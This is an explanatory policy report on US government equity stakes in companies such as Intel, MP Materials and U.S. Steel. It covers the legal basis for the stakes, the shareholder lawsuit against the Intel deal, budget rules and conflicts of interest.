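Intel's foundry lost $1.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, slightly less than the $2.1 billion it lost in the previous quarter (Hsiao, 2026, *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*). Intel has cut the cost of 18A, its most advanced production process, by 40%, though the savings are reaching some products sooner than others. Foundry revenue rose 58% in a year to $6.7 billion, but that figure includes chips made for the rest of Intel.

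Outside customers brought in only $293 million in the second quarter, according to FN2's *Intel Corp. earnings overview* (2026), an automated summary of Intel's results. In November 2025 there were reports that Intel's Arizona site had started packaging chips for Nvidia, Tesla and Microsoft. Packaging, which means assembling and connecting finished chips, is a useful business but doesn't bring work to the factories that print the circuits.

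The government's money is small compared with what Intel's foundry needs. Intel planned to spend more than $20 billion on factories and equipment in 2026 alone, while the government promised $11.1 billion in total. The stake may have helped Intel more by raising its share price. In August 2026 Intel sold new shares at $95 each and raised $19.7 billion after fees, which it couldn't have done on similar terms a year earlier. By late November the investors who bought those shares had lost about 40%. If political favour had inflated the price, those investors paid for part of Intel's support.

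Intel's warnings about its next production process, 14A, have become milder. In January 2026 it told investors that it might pause or abandon 14A if it couldn't find a significant outside customer. Its corresponding list of risks in August doesn't mention a pause, and refers to Intel's investments in expanding its factories. Intel still describes the significant customers as "potential". Apple would be such a customer, but Lincicome wrote in August that the deal Trump announced in June was still unconfirmed.

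## What law allows the purchases, and who can order a sale?

Congress never voted on whether the government should own part of Intel. The CHIPS Act, which supplied the money, neither permits nor forbids the Commerce Department to take shares in return. In most of the other deals, officials have relied on similar gaps in the law, treating a broad power to make grants or contracts as a power to take shares. *The Shareholder President* (Strada, 2025) calls the Intel purchase unprecedented because there was no emergency, no authorising law and no stated timeline for exit.

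The administration hasn't published a detailed legal case for the purchases. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, reconstructs one by asking whether some law can be read as allowing a stake and whether another law forbids it anyway. The answers also matter for unwinding a stake, because a court could cancel one that an agency had no power to acquire.

### The powers behind the deals

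| Deal | Power the government appears to use | Does the law mention shares? |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | CHIPS Act grants and "other transactions" | No |
| MP Materials | Defense Production Act, Title III | No |
| US Steel veto | Defense Production Act, section 721 (review of foreign takeovers) | No |
| Development Finance Corporation (DFC) purchases | The 2018 law that created the DFC | Yes, for minority stakes |

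The CHIPS Act lets Commerce give chipmakers financial assistance to build factories in the United States. The law that funded it also lets the department enter into contracts, grants and "other transactions" (agreements that don't fit the standard categories) on terms it thinks appropriate. Commerce would probably have to argue that buying shares is a kind of financial assistance. Harrell calls that reading expansive but not implausible. Datta points to another clause that lets Commerce require companies to make payments as a condition of support.

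In 2022 Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed requiring Commerce to take warrants or shares from the companies it funded, but the Senate never adopted their amendment. The Biden administration took this as one sign that Congress wanted only grants and loans. That evidence is a little weak, because senators could oppose mandatory stakes without wanting to ban voluntary ones. Harrell objects that Congress provided the money to get factories built, but Commerce released Intel from most of its commitments to build them. He concludes that the deal appears to violate the spirit of the law but probably complies with the letter.

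The most likely legal basis for the MP Materials purchase is Title III of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. It allows the president to "make provision" for buying industrial resources and developing production, "without regard to the limitations of existing law". Harrell thinks this is broad enough to cover buying shares if the company agrees. Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department’s Equity Stakes*, thinks it probably isn't.

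Press's best argument is about procedure. Before using this power, the president must personally certify that a shortfall threatens national defence, that industry won't fix it in time, and that the purchase is the most practical and cost-effective remedy. He must then notify Congress in writing, and Congress must already have authorised any spending above $50 million. The president can waive these requirements to avert a shortfall. According to Press, Congress has received no notice and the government has never disclosed a waiver.

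His argument from history is less convincing. Title II of the original Act allowed the government to requisition property, and Congress let it expire in 1953. Press reasons that much of Title II would have been pointless if Title III already let the government acquire parts of companies. But requisitioning means taking property whether or not the owner agrees, and Congress could have wanted that power as well as a power to buy from willing sellers.

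The Defense Department has also cited its Industrial Base Fund, which supports military suppliers. In 2025 Congress gave the fund more than $8 billion, including $5 billion for "investments in critical minerals supply chains", which can include buying shares. That December, however, Congress listed the forms that payments from the fund could take, and share purchases weren't among them. The list came too late to affect the MP Materials purchase, but it is a problem for the $1 billion investment in L3Harris's missile business that the Department announced in January 2026.

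The White House budget office asked Congress to use the 2026 defence bill to give the Defense Department explicit power to buy shares, but Congress didn't. Agencies sometimes ask for a power they think they already have, to remove any doubt. Still, the request suggests that officials saw a gap in the department's authority.

The government's veto power at US Steel came out of its review of the takeover by Nippon Steel of Japan. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of federal agencies, examines foreign takeovers for risks to national security. It can "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce any agreement or condition" that reduces such a risk. It has normally used contracts, for example to keep American customers' data in the country. Harrell sees nothing in the wording that rules out a golden share, since the companies could always have abandoned the takeover.

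The condition still has to address a security risk that the takeover creates. Datta doubts that the veto over relocating jobs and reducing planned investments has much to do with national security. That is probably the best ground for challenging the golden share, but the companies that could raise it accepted the deal.

The DFC has a much stronger legal basis for buying shares. Congress set it up to promote economic development around the world, and expressly allowed it to buy shares or "otherwise acquire" them, as long as it remains a minority investor. Harrell suggests that the phrase "otherwise acquire" might even let the DFC accept shares that a company hands over under an agreement with a different agency. *Trump Administration's Dealing in Companies Is on Shaky Ground*, a Financial Times article by a former Pentagon official, lists the Small Business Administration as another agency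 with this power, but not Commerce, Defense or Energy, which made most of the purchases since 2025.

### Laws that might forbid a stake

The main candidate is the Government Corporation Control Act of 1945, which lets an agency "establish or acquire a corporation to act as an agency" only if a law specifically authorises this. Congress wanted to control government bodies set up as companies, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public electricity producer.

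In the 1990s the executive branch appears to have read the Act as a possible bar on buying shares, especially a controlling block. The only court to consider the Act's scope was more lenient, suggesting the test that the Supreme Court used in 1995 to decide whether Amtrak, the passenger railway, counts as part of the government. The Intel stake appears to comply under either reading, because the government owns less than a tenth of the company, has promised most of its votes to the board, and doesn't use Intel to carry out an agency's functions. A majority stake would be harder to defend, though the Defense Department could argue that the "without regard" wording in Title III overrides the 1945 Act.

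A challenger could also invoke the Supreme Court's major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to speak clearly if it wants an agency to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. A single purchase of $8.9 billion might not qualify. The challenger would have a stronger argument if they described it as part of a programme covering more than 40 companies that Congress has never debated as a whole.

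### Why so few people sue

In 1952 President Truman seized the country's steel mills during a labour dispute. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled the seizure unlawful. The companies involved since 2025 have all formally agreed to their deals, though some perhaps did so under pressure. A company that sues to void its own agreement risks losing the money and goodwill that came with it.

Other people could sue, but they would first have to show that the stake had harmed them in a way the courts recognise. Harrell suggests three possible challengers: a company that lost a grant because it refused to give up shares, a competitor, and a shareholder whose holding the government diluted.

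Press adds a legal challenge that applies only to military suppliers. A company that loses a bid for a federal contract can file a bid protest, asking a court to review the award. If the Defense Department bought rocket motors from L3Harris instead of a rival, the rival could argue that the Department couldn't judge the bids fairly because it profits when L3Harris does well. No court has decided such a case, and the procurement rules don't seem to have been written for an agency with a financial interest in a bidder.

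### The Intel shareholder's lawsuit

On 5 March 2026, Richard Paisner filed the Delaware lawsuit that brought Intel's notes about the deal to light. It is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go mainly to the company. The defendants are Intel's directors, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department.

In *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint*, Paisner (2026) argues that no law allows Commerce to own Intel shares, which would make the contract void. He also accuses the directors of wasting the company's assets by exchanging shares for money the government already owed it. In his account, they failed to inform themselves properly, considered no alternatives, and feared that Trump would attack them publicly as he had attacked the chief executive. Intel's law firm, Skadden, had promised $100 million of free legal work to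 causes the administration supported.

The claim that Intel got nothing is open to dispute. By the end of June 2025, Intel had requested only $850 million for work it had completed but not been paid for. Most of the other $4.8 billion of the grant still formally depended on reaching milestones, and Intel was slowing construction in Ohio. Getting all of the money at once, with most of the conditions removed, therefore had some value to Intel.

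Paisner can reasonably reply that early payment was a poor return for a tenth of Intel if the company would have received the money within a year or two anyway. Intel said it had already spent about as much on eligible costs as the whole grant was worth, and its finance chief told investors in December 2024 that the grant agreement was "ironclad".

Paisner objects to the voting terms. He says Intel could have issued the government nonvoting shares, which would have limited the government's influence without giving the directors a block of loyal votes.

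Commerce moved the case from a Delaware state court to the federal court there on 10 April (Bloomberg Law, *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court*, 2026). Justia's case record, *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), shows that Intel and its directors asked Judge Richard Andrews on 21 May to dismiss the case, arguing that the board had won better terms, and that Commerce filed a separate motion the same day.

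The hearing on 10 December is on a motion to dismiss, so the judge won't decide whether Paisner's account is true. At this stage, a court normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. A company's board usually decides whether the company sues, so Paisner must also show that it would have been futile to ask Intel's directors to sue themselves. If the judge dismisses the case on that ground, the legality of the stake will remain undecided.

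If Paisner wins everything he asks for, the court will declare the agreement void, cancel the government's shares and warrant, and return the escrowed shares to Intel. He doesn't propose that Intel repay any of the about $6 billion it has received under the deal. Commerce would surely object, and might ask for the money back or for the old milestones to apply again.

A sale in the meantime would complicate the remedy, and Commerce has been free to sell its shares since August. A judge would be much more reluctant to cancel shares that pension funds had bought in good faith than shares the government still held, and might order a payment instead.

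A ruling that the CHIPS Act gives Commerce no power to own shares would cast doubt on most of the department's other deals, including the quantum and chip awards it hasn't yet made final. Other federal judges wouldn't have to follow the ruling, but it would give shareholders of other companies a reason to sue. If the court ruled only that Intel's directors broke their duties, the decision would affect Intel alone.

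### Who can order a sale

The agency that holds the shares would carry out the sale. That is the Commerce Department for Intel and the Defense Department for MP Materials. Nobody below the president has authority over all the holdings. The president can direct the secretaries and dismiss one who refuses, so in practice he could order them to sell everything the contracts allow or to keep all of it.

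The Constitution gives Congress control over the disposal of federal property, so an agency needs legal authority to sell as well as to buy. The TARP law of 2008 expressly allowed the Treasury secretary to sell what the programme had bought. The CHIPS Act has no equivalent clause for shares, so Commerce would presumably rely on the same broad wording about contracts and transactions that it used to acquire them. If that wording doesn't cover shares, the authority to sell them would also be in doubt, but few people would have a reason to challenge a sale at a fair price.

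Congress could also order a sale by passing a law. Intel's agreement allows for this by letting Commerce change the terms on its own to comply with later legislation. But the president could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Under the Miscellaneous Receipts Act, an agency that sells shares or collects dividends must deposit the money in the Treasury unless Congress has provided otherwise. If Commerce sold its Intel shares for $16.7 billion, it couldn't spend the money on another chip factory without a new vote in Congress. Congress made an exception for the DFC in December 2025, when it created a revolving fund that allows the agency to reinvest what its stakes earn.

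### How the budget counts shares

Federal budget rules favour loans over shares. Since 1990, agencies have recorded a loan at its expected lifetime cost, so an agency that expects to lose 5% of what it lends can make $2 billion of loans with a $100 million budget. When an agency buys shares, it normally records the full price as spending, as it would a grant, even though the government can sell the shares. The same budget therefore buys only $100 million of shares.

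Datta blames this rule for the DFC making little use of its power to buy shares. The rule did not discourage Commerce from taking shares in Intel, because Congress had already provided the money as grants, and exchanging a grant for shares adds nothing to recorded spending. This may help explain why the administration has so often asked for stakes from companies already in line for federal money.

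Gains don't count in the budget until the government sells, so the paper gain of more than $10 billion on the Intel shares that Commerce owns outright has not reduced the deficit. The full proceeds of a sale would count in the year it happened, cutting that year's deficit by about $16.7 billion at late-November prices. A president who wanted a smaller deficit before an election would therefore have a reason to sell, whether or not the price was good.

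Losses are just as hard to see. The budget recorded the full price of Intel's shares as spending at the start, so it would show no new cost if they became worthless. An administration could hold a failing stake for years without the loss appearing in the deficit. Congress avoided part of this problem with TARP by requiring the budget to record the estimated lifetime cost of the program's purchases.

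### Bills in Congress

The Senate's version of the 2027 defence bill would give the Pentagon explicit power to buy shares in companies, which Congress withheld a year earlier. According to Press, it would place that power in the Office of Strategic Capital, which finances companies important to defence, and stop the Department from using the Industrial Base Fund to buy shares. It would also limit how much the office could invest and in which fields. Williams (2026) reported in June, in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*, that the drafting committee also wanted an oversight board and mandatory briefings.

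These rules mostly cover buying. Press mentions no maximum holding period and no duty to sell. The board and the briefings would make the Pentagon's holdings easier to see, but the scheme would not cover Commerce, which holds the Intel stake and most of the others.

The House and Senate haven't yet passed a common text. On 10 November a coalition wrote to the leaders of both chambers' armed services committees to oppose putting government ownership into law, according to the R Street Institute's *Coalition Warns Against Plan to Codify Government Ownership of Equity Stakes* (2026). DeHaven (2026), in *Congress Should Stop, Not Enshrine, Equity Stakes in Private Companies by Government*, wants Congress to make clear that the executive branch can't acquire any stakes. The former Pentagon official in the Financial Times wants Congress to allow them under strict rules, including a ban on conflicts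 of interest. Both sides object to agencies deciding the limits of their own powers, as they do now.

Congress faced the same choice with the Defense Production Act. Title III was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and lawmakers considered using its renewal to explicitly authorise the president to take equity stakes. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, objects that presidents of both parties have already stretched the law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries, and this authority would give them another way to do so.

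Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the administration was still directing Defense Production Act money to energy projects in late October, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. That doesn't show that Congress had renewed Title III, since agencies can keep paying out money they committed before a deadline.

An expiry wouldn't unwind the existing deals either. Under the Act's terms, contracts the government signed earlier remain in force, so the Defense Department would keep its MP Materials shares and would still have to support the price of the company's products. The power to review foreign takeovers has no expiry date, and neither does the US Steel veto that came from it.

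## Why take shares instead of giving grants, lending or taxing?

The US government can support a company without owning any of it, by giving it a grant, lending it money, cutting its taxes or promising to buy its products. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave the simplest reason for wanting shares as well when he told CNBC, days before the Intel deal, that "We should get an equity stake for our money" (Fortune, 2025). Trump then promised more such deals, and his adviser Kevin Hassett linked them to a future sovereign wealth fund, according to McNamee's *Intel warns US govt stake could impact international sales*. Economists and former officials make a broader case for public stakes, though several of them dislike the administration's version.

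### A share of the gains

Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London, argues that taxpayers who carry the risk of failure should also profit from success. *The state is America's biggest venture capitalist. Tesla and Solyndra prove it* (Mazzucato, 2026) compares two companies that the Energy Department supported in 2009. The department guaranteed $465 million of loans to Tesla and $500 million to Solyndra, which made solar panels. Solyndra went bankrupt two years later, at the public's expense. Tesla thrived, but the government got no part of the gain. The contract entitled the government to three million Tesla shares only if the company failed, when they would have been worth little. Mazzucato would have reversed the condition, so that the gain on Tesla could cover the loss on Solyndra.

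Congress has sometimes applied this principle. It insisted on warrants when it rescued Chrysler in 1980, and Datta notes that the 2008 TARP law also required warrants or similar instruments, so that taxpayers would share in any recovery.

How much the public gets back depends on the tool. Suppose the state puts $100 million into a company whose shares cost $10 each. It could give the money as a grant or lend it for five years at 5% interest. It could also make the same loan and take a warrant to buy two million shares at $10 each, or it could buy ten million shares outright. Five years later, the company has failed, or its shares have risen to $12 or $50. If it fails, lenders recover 30% of their money and shareholders get nothing. For simplicity, the share price doesn't depend on the tool.

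| Support of $100m | Failure | Modest success ($12) | Great success ($50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Loan | $30m | $125m | $125m |
| Loan with warrant | $30m | $129m | $205m |
| Shares | $0 | $120m | $500m |

Shares return less than a plain loan unless the company does very well, when they return four times as much. If the state backed many such companies, and 50% failed, 40% had modest success and 10% did very well, it would get back an average of $98 million per company from shares, $87 million from loans with warrants and $78 million from plain loans. None of these averages would cover the state's own borrowing costs. If half failed and the other half had only modest success, shares would return an average of $60 million, while plain loans would still return $78 million.

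The financial case for shares therefore depends on owning a few big winners. Tesla is easy to pick in hindsight, but a government that buys shares in only a handful of companies may not own one that does as well.

### The share the state already takes in tax

One reply to Mazzucato is that the state already shares in every company's success through tax. If a company makes $100 million before tax, the 21% federal corporate tax takes $21 million and leaves $79 million for the owners, whether the company pays it out or reinvests it. A 10% stake would give the state a claim on another $7.9 million, for a total of $28.9 million. The tax claim is more than two and a half times as large as the claim from the stake, and the state gets it without buying anything.

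In *Government as Owner*, a 2025 Kent Clark Center poll of finance economists, MIT finance professor Jonathan Parker says that non-voting shares work like a tax on dividends once a company has issued them to the government.

The public did get something from Tesla's success, because the company's profits and its employees' wages are taxable. But companies that never had public help pay the same taxes, so those taxes don't compensate the government for the particular risk it took on Tesla. A start-up may also be worth billions of dollars years before it owes any corporate tax, and a state that owned shares could sell them in the meantime.

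However, a stake costs money. If the state pays the market price, the extra 7.9% is what it bought, and any private investor could have bought the same. It rewards public risk only if the state gets the shares below the market price or in return for some other help. A warrant attached to a loan provides that reward without the state paying for shares at the start, which is why Datta prefers warrants for established companies that can already raise money.

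### Capital without a repayment schedule

Some companies can't use a loan. A company with no sales would have to pay interest out of the cash it needs to keep building. Daleep Singh, a White House economic adviser under President Biden, says shares make the most sense where a company needs a lot of money up front, may take more than ten years to earn a good return, and faces risks that private investors can't easily judge.

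Lenders can't make up for a high risk of failure by charging more interest. Joseph Stiglitz and Andrew Weiss explained why in 1981, and Moyer applies their argument to new factories. A $100 million factory with an even chance of being worth $300 million or nothing is worth $150 million on average, so it is a good investment. But a lender who loses everything half the time would need $200 million back from each success to break even, which means charging 100% interest. Careful borrowers, who expect to repay, would refuse such a loan. Most of those who accepted it would be unlikely to succeed, so the lender's losses would rise further. Many lenders won't lend to these projects at any interest rate. A shareholder can accept the same odds, because a large enough share of the $300 million makes up for the failures.

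Venture capital funds buy shares in risky companies for this reason. Moyer sees a funding gap at the next stage, when a company has outgrown those funds and needs hundreds of millions or billions of dollars for its first full-sized factory.

One objection is that private investors may be staying away because the project is bad. Bob Pozen, a former president of the fund manager Fidelity, argued in a 2026 debate that officials don't have the skills to pick winners, especially where technology changes quickly (Open to Debate, *Government as Shareholder*). Singh answers that the government knows more than investors do about some risks, such as geopolitics and regulation. That argument is persuasive for a rare-earth mine whose survival depends on Chinese trade policy. It is much less persuasive for a choice between rival designs of quantum computer, where officials have no obvious advantage.

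Moyer points out that the government taxes or borrows the money it invests, which leaves less for private investment, and that an engineer who goes to work on a subsidised chip factory is no longer available to a quantum start-up.

The argument also doesn't apply to the largest deal, Intel, which had no trouble raising money and had just agreed to sell $2 billion of shares to SoftBank. *Uncle Sam Shouldn't Own Intel Stock* (Schmidt and Fisher, 2025) makes this point against the stake. Schmidt and Fisher, who ran the Commerce Department's CHIPS programme under Biden, don't oppose equity in principle, and can imagine it working for a strategically important start-up that can't find private capital. Commerce's more recent research awards are closer to that description. The law firm Covington told applicants in *U.S. Department of Commerce Opens New Funding Opportunity for Semiconductor R&D*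 (2025) that the department might expect shares in return.

### Influence over security decisions

Grants and loans can carry conditions, but the government has to think of them in advance. A shareholder with votes or a board seat can respond to decisions as they come up. The Berggruen Institute's *Public Equity Stakes in U.S. Economic Policymaking* identifies this as the main difference between a stake and a loan or grant. In 2026, Richard Falkenrath, a former homeland security adviser to George W. Bush, argued that regulation of powerful technology companies comes after they have released their products. A shareholder, he said, can learn of decisions earlier and try to change them.

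Pozen replied that Falkenrath had misunderstood what shareholders are entitled to. He said index funds together hold more than 30% of most listed companies, and asked whether that gets them inside information. Private equity firms get it by negotiating for it or buying control. The government's Intel stake gives it neither information rights nor a board seat. Falkenrath's best example, the golden share in US Steel, supports having a veto rather than a financial stake.

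Critics on the left think Washington has asked for too little. LPE Project's *Intel and the New State Capitalism* objects that taxpayers bear Intel's risks without any control over the company. Lenore Palladino, an economist at the University of Massachusetts, wants public stakes to carry voting rights, and wants the directors who represent them to have a legal duty to the public interest. In the Roosevelt Institute's *Take Equity Stakes for Public Purposes*, she gives the example of General Motors, which the government rescued in the financial crisis before selling its shares. In 2023 GM announced $10 billion of share buybacks while cutting its investment in electric cars. Palladino argues that a government that still owned shares could have defended that investment.

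It could have, if it had kept enough votes and wanted to. But the votes would have passed from one president to the next, and a president who disliked electric cars could have used them to speed up the cuts. Any influence that comes with shares belongs to whoever is in office, and the officials who negotiate a stake can't know who that will be.

Moyer recommends trying narrower tools first, such as reviews of foreign takeovers, export controls and supply-chain rules in government contracts. Controlling stakes and golden shares would be exceptions that need explicit support in law. Some companies don't want the government as an owner. The battery start-up Pure Lithium refused the administration's demand for control, according to DeHaven's *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* (2026). DeHaven adds that refusing is harder for a company that needs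 a federal permit or is waiting for money it has been promised, as Intel was.

In the Kent Clark Center's poll, taken only weeks after the Intel deal, 67% of economists, weighted by confidence, agreed that government stakes measurably hurt companies' performance, and more than 80% that they substantially damage corporate governance. These are expert opinions about stakes in general. Parker thought that small non-voting holdings do no measurable harm to governance, but that the possibility of meddling does.

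### Drawing in private money

Supporters also expect a public stake to attract other investors by signalling that the company matters to the government. CSIS illustrates this with the more than $450 billion of private investment in American chipmaking since the CHIPS Act passed in 2022. But companies announced most of that investment when the government was offering grants, loans and tax credits without taking shares in return, which suggests that equity wasn't necessary.

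The MP Materials deal is better evidence, since private banks helped arrange more than $1 billion of debt for the company. Moyer attributes that to the government's purchase and price guarantees. The shares may also have reassured the banks, but lenders care mostly about guaranteed income.

Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel came less than a month after the government's. Many analysts wondered whether Nvidia, which needs export licences, was trying to please the White House. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration was not involved in the partnership. If he is right, the deal might have happened without the government's stake. If the analysts' suspicion is correct, the stake did attract the money, but through political pressure on a company that may have had better uses for it. Campbell Harvey of Duke University warned in the Kent Clark Center's poll that companies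 could give business to the state's favourite in this way, at the expense of their own shareholders.

### What rival states do

American companies often compete with companies backed by foreign governments. CSIS's *Securing the U.S. Industrial Base in Semiconductors* lists subsidies, tax incentives and direct investment among the ways other states support advanced chipmaking. Datta's clearest example is nuclear power, where China and Russia offer to build, own and operate a plant in another country and to provide all the money, as both owner and lender. The United States long offered only loans, which are little use to a country already deep in debt. In 2018, Congress let the Development Finance Corporation buy shares, partly to close this gap.

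That argument is convincing when a foreign customer is choosing between two offers. It is harder to apply to American companies, because they can sell shares to private investors in the world's deepest capital markets.

Yasheng Huang, an economist at MIT, argued in the 2026 debate that the US can compete with China without copying it. He noted that some of the most competitive Chinese companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek and the carmaker BYD, aren't state-owned. A search engine created by the Chinese government has a smaller market share than Google, which is banned in China. His examples are stronger evidence against governments running companies than against their owning a tenth of one. Supporters of government stakes can also point to rare earths, where Beijing's backing has given China more than 90% of the world's refining.

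### The cost gap that the CHIPS Act was meant to close

Congress passed the CHIPS Act because chip factories cost more in the United States than in Asia. *The Trump Administration Should Refrain From Taking Equity in Semiconductor Companies* (2025), by the technology-policy think tank ITIF, estimates that a chip factory costs about 30% less to build in Asia than in the United States, and about 50% less in China. Over ten years, building and running one in the United States costs 25–50% more than elsewhere, and foreign subsidies account for 40–70% of the difference.

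Buying shares at the market price doesn't offset the higher cost of building a factory in the United States. Suppose a factory would cost $10 billion in Ohio and $7 billion in Asia. A $3 billion grant for building in Ohio makes the two equally attractive. If the government instead buys $3 billion of new shares at the market price, the company gets the same cash, but its existing owners give up $3 billion worth of the company in return. Building in Ohio still costs them $3 billion more than building in Asia, and the company could have raised the same money for an Asian factory by selling the shares to a pension fund.

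If a government pays more for shares than they are worth, the excess is a subsidy. In general, the more of its money the state expects to get back, the less help it is giving. Harrell reports that when Commerce was setting up the programme, most chipmakers would have refused money that came with a demand for shares, and would have kept manufacturing in Asia.

By 2025 Intel was weaker and had already done much of the spending the grant was supposed to encourage. Harvey called the stake the "least worst option", since the other makers of advanced chips, TSMC and Samsung, are based in places the United States can't rely on. Schmidt and Fisher share the worry about Taiwan but say Intel's foundry needed customers more than capital. They wanted the government to push large chip buyers towards Intel, which it could do without owning any of the company.

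ITIF also predicted that diluting Intel's owners would make it harder or more expensive for the company to sell shares later. That hasn't happened so far. Intel raised almost $20 billion in August 2026 at more than four times the price the government had paid.

### Profit sharing without shares

The Biden administration had already used upside-sharing clauses to recover some of the public's money when returns were unexpectedly high. NIST, the Commerce agency that ran the programme, required the clauses of any company receiving more than $150 million in grants, according to its fact sheet *Catalyzing Private Investment* (2023). The clauses also discouraged companies from understating their expected profits to get larger grants, because NIST based the size of each grant, usually 5–15% of a project's capital spending, partly on the project's expected returns.

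Intel's *Direct Funding Agreement* (2024) shows how the clause worked. Each year, accountants would add up all the cash a project had produced so far, before any debt payments. If the total exceeded an agreed threshold, Intel owed a percentage of the excess, minus what it had already paid. The contract lists these percentages, which are confidential, for the projects in Arizona, Ohio and New Mexico but not Oregon. Intel's payments on a project could not exceed 75% of the grant money the project had received.

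Ohio's grant was worth up to $1.5 billion, so Intel's payments for that project were capped at $1.125 billion. Suppose the threshold was $5 billion and Intel's rate was 20%. If the Ohio factory produced $8 billion in cash, Intel would owe 20% of the $3 billion above the threshold, or $600 million. If it produced $12 billion, the formula would give $1.4 billion, but the cap would limit Intel's payment to $1.125 billion.

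Upside sharing could have brought the government at most about $4.5 billion across the three projects. By November 2026, the government's paper gain on its Intel shares was more than twice that. But upside sharing would have paid out only if the American factories did better than expected, while the shares can also rise because Intel sells more of its processors, wherever it makes them. The government couldn't have lost money on the clause if Intel's share price fell, and the clause gave it no votes. The clause also applied only for a set term, so the government would have had nothing to sell afterwards.

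When the Commerce Department gave up its profit-sharing clause in August 2025, Intel said that removing the clause and the clawback terms would create "permanency of capital". Mazzucato had praised the CHIPS Act's profit sharing and wanted its other conditions to go further. In Marketplace's *Trump 2.0 to embrace state capitalism without the strategy* (2025), she described the administration's stakes as a step back from the industrial policy that came before them.

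## What changes when the shareholder is also the regulator and the customer?

The US government is one of Intel's largest shareholders, and it also regulates the company and buys from it. The Commerce Department, which holds the shares, decides which advanced chips American companies may export. The Defense Department pays Intel for secure chips, and the president sets tariffs on chips that Intel's competitors make abroad. Unlike a pension fund that owns Intel shares, the government makes decisions that can help or hurt the company.

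A government in this position may be tempted to use its public powers to raise the value of its shares. It may also use special shareholder rights to get results it would otherwise have to legislate or pay for, as the Trump administration has done at U.S. Steel.

### The veto over U.S. Steel

Nippon Steel agreed to buy U.S. Steel in December 2023, but President Biden prohibited the purchase in January 2025 on national security grounds. Trump allowed it that June, on condition that the companies sign a security agreement and give the government a golden share. The share pays no dividend and the government can't transfer it (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025, *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*). The share lets the government appoint one director and block a list of decisions.

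Some of the vetoes have end dates. U.S. Steel needs consent through 2035 to close, idle or sell its plants, except Granite City Works in Illinois, where the requirement runs through 2027. It needs consent through 2030 to cut employees' base pay. It also needs consent to reduce or delay $10.8 billion of promised investment, buy an American competitor, change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh. Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025), a repost of a CNBC report, lists no end date for these last vetoes.

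The company's charter gives the vetoes to Trump by name, then to the Treasury and Commerce departments once he leaves office. A former official who worked on reviews of foreign takeovers told CNBC that this was arguably for show, because both departments report to the president anyway.

In November 2025, Trump delegated the vetoes over U.S. Steel to William Kimmitt, the Commerce under secretary for international trade. Trump appointed David Shapiro, the Commerce lawyer who had pressed Intel to accept the government's stake, as director. Kimmitt also heads the agency that calculates anti-dumping duties, which are extra tariffs on foreign goods sold too cheaply in the United States. U.S. Steel has often asked for such duties, so it needs the same official's goodwill both when it wants to close plants and when it files complaints against foreign competitors.

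The administration used the golden share within three months. U.S. Steel had shut the last blast furnace at Granite City in 2023, but the plant still rolled steel slabs from elsewhere into sheet. In September 2025 the company said it would stop the rolling too, while continuing to pay the roughly 800 workers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told U.S. Steel that Trump would use his veto, according to a White House statement in WTTW's *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel’s Decision* (2025). The company reversed its decision, saying it had found "a solution", and declined to discuss the White House's account.

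The White House said it intervened by threatening to use the golden share, and the threat seems to have been enough. That left no formal decision for a court or Congress to examine.

The Cato Institute argues that the intervention props up inefficient production at the expense of the company's customers. American industries that use steel are much larger than the steel industry, so on this view the wider economy loses. Supporters can point to evidence that the plant still had value, though managers had wanted to run it down. In December 2025 U.S. Steel decided to restart one of the plant's blast furnaces, and by the end of March 2026 it was running again with about 400 new employees, according to AIST's *U. S. Steel Resumes Operations on Granite City Works’ Blast Furnace B* (2026).

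U.S. Steel (2025) attributed the restart to customer demand and said the golden share had nothing to do with it, as SMM's *US Steel Restarts Blast Furnace at Granite City Works* (2025) reported. That may be true, but a company that has to keep a plant and its workers anyway has more reason to find a use for them. Analysts also told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Newsday, that tariffs under Trump and Biden had strengthened the American steel market. If so, steel buyers paid for some of the demand that made the intervention look sensible. There will be a better test of the company's explanation after 2027, when U.S. Steel can close Granite City without asking the government.

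The golden share also affected U.S. Steel's talks with its union, the United Steelworkers. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), reprinted from Bloomberg Law, quotes labour experts who thought the union would benefit because it already had job protections it would normally have to bargain for. They expected the union to demand similar terms from Cleveland-Cliffs, a rival steelmaker with no golden share. But the golden share's veto doesn't stop U.S. Steel from moving work to its non-union plants within the United States, which was the union's main worry about the takeover.

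In November 2026 the union reached agreements with both companies. Cleveland-Cliffs agreed to raise base wages by more than 18% and to invest in its plants (Inside INdiana Business' *Cleveland-Cliffs, United Steelworkers reach agreement on labor contracts* (2026)). U.S. Steel's tentative agreement includes $4.5 billion of investment at sites where the union represents workers (WPXI's *United Steelworkers reach tentative agreement with US Steel on new contract* (2026)). The golden share does not protect the union against non-union plants, so the union had to bargain for that protection. It is hard to tell whether the share helped the union get better terms, because unions commonly seek matching contracts from competing steelmakers.

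### Steering customers towards Intel

The government has no veto at Intel, but it has influence over companies that might become Intel's customers. In August 2025, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, went to Washington to argue against a proposed 100% tariff on imported chips, according to eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026), which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. Trump and Lutnick reportedly pressed him to have Intel make some of Apple's chips, and Apple got an exemption from the tariff.

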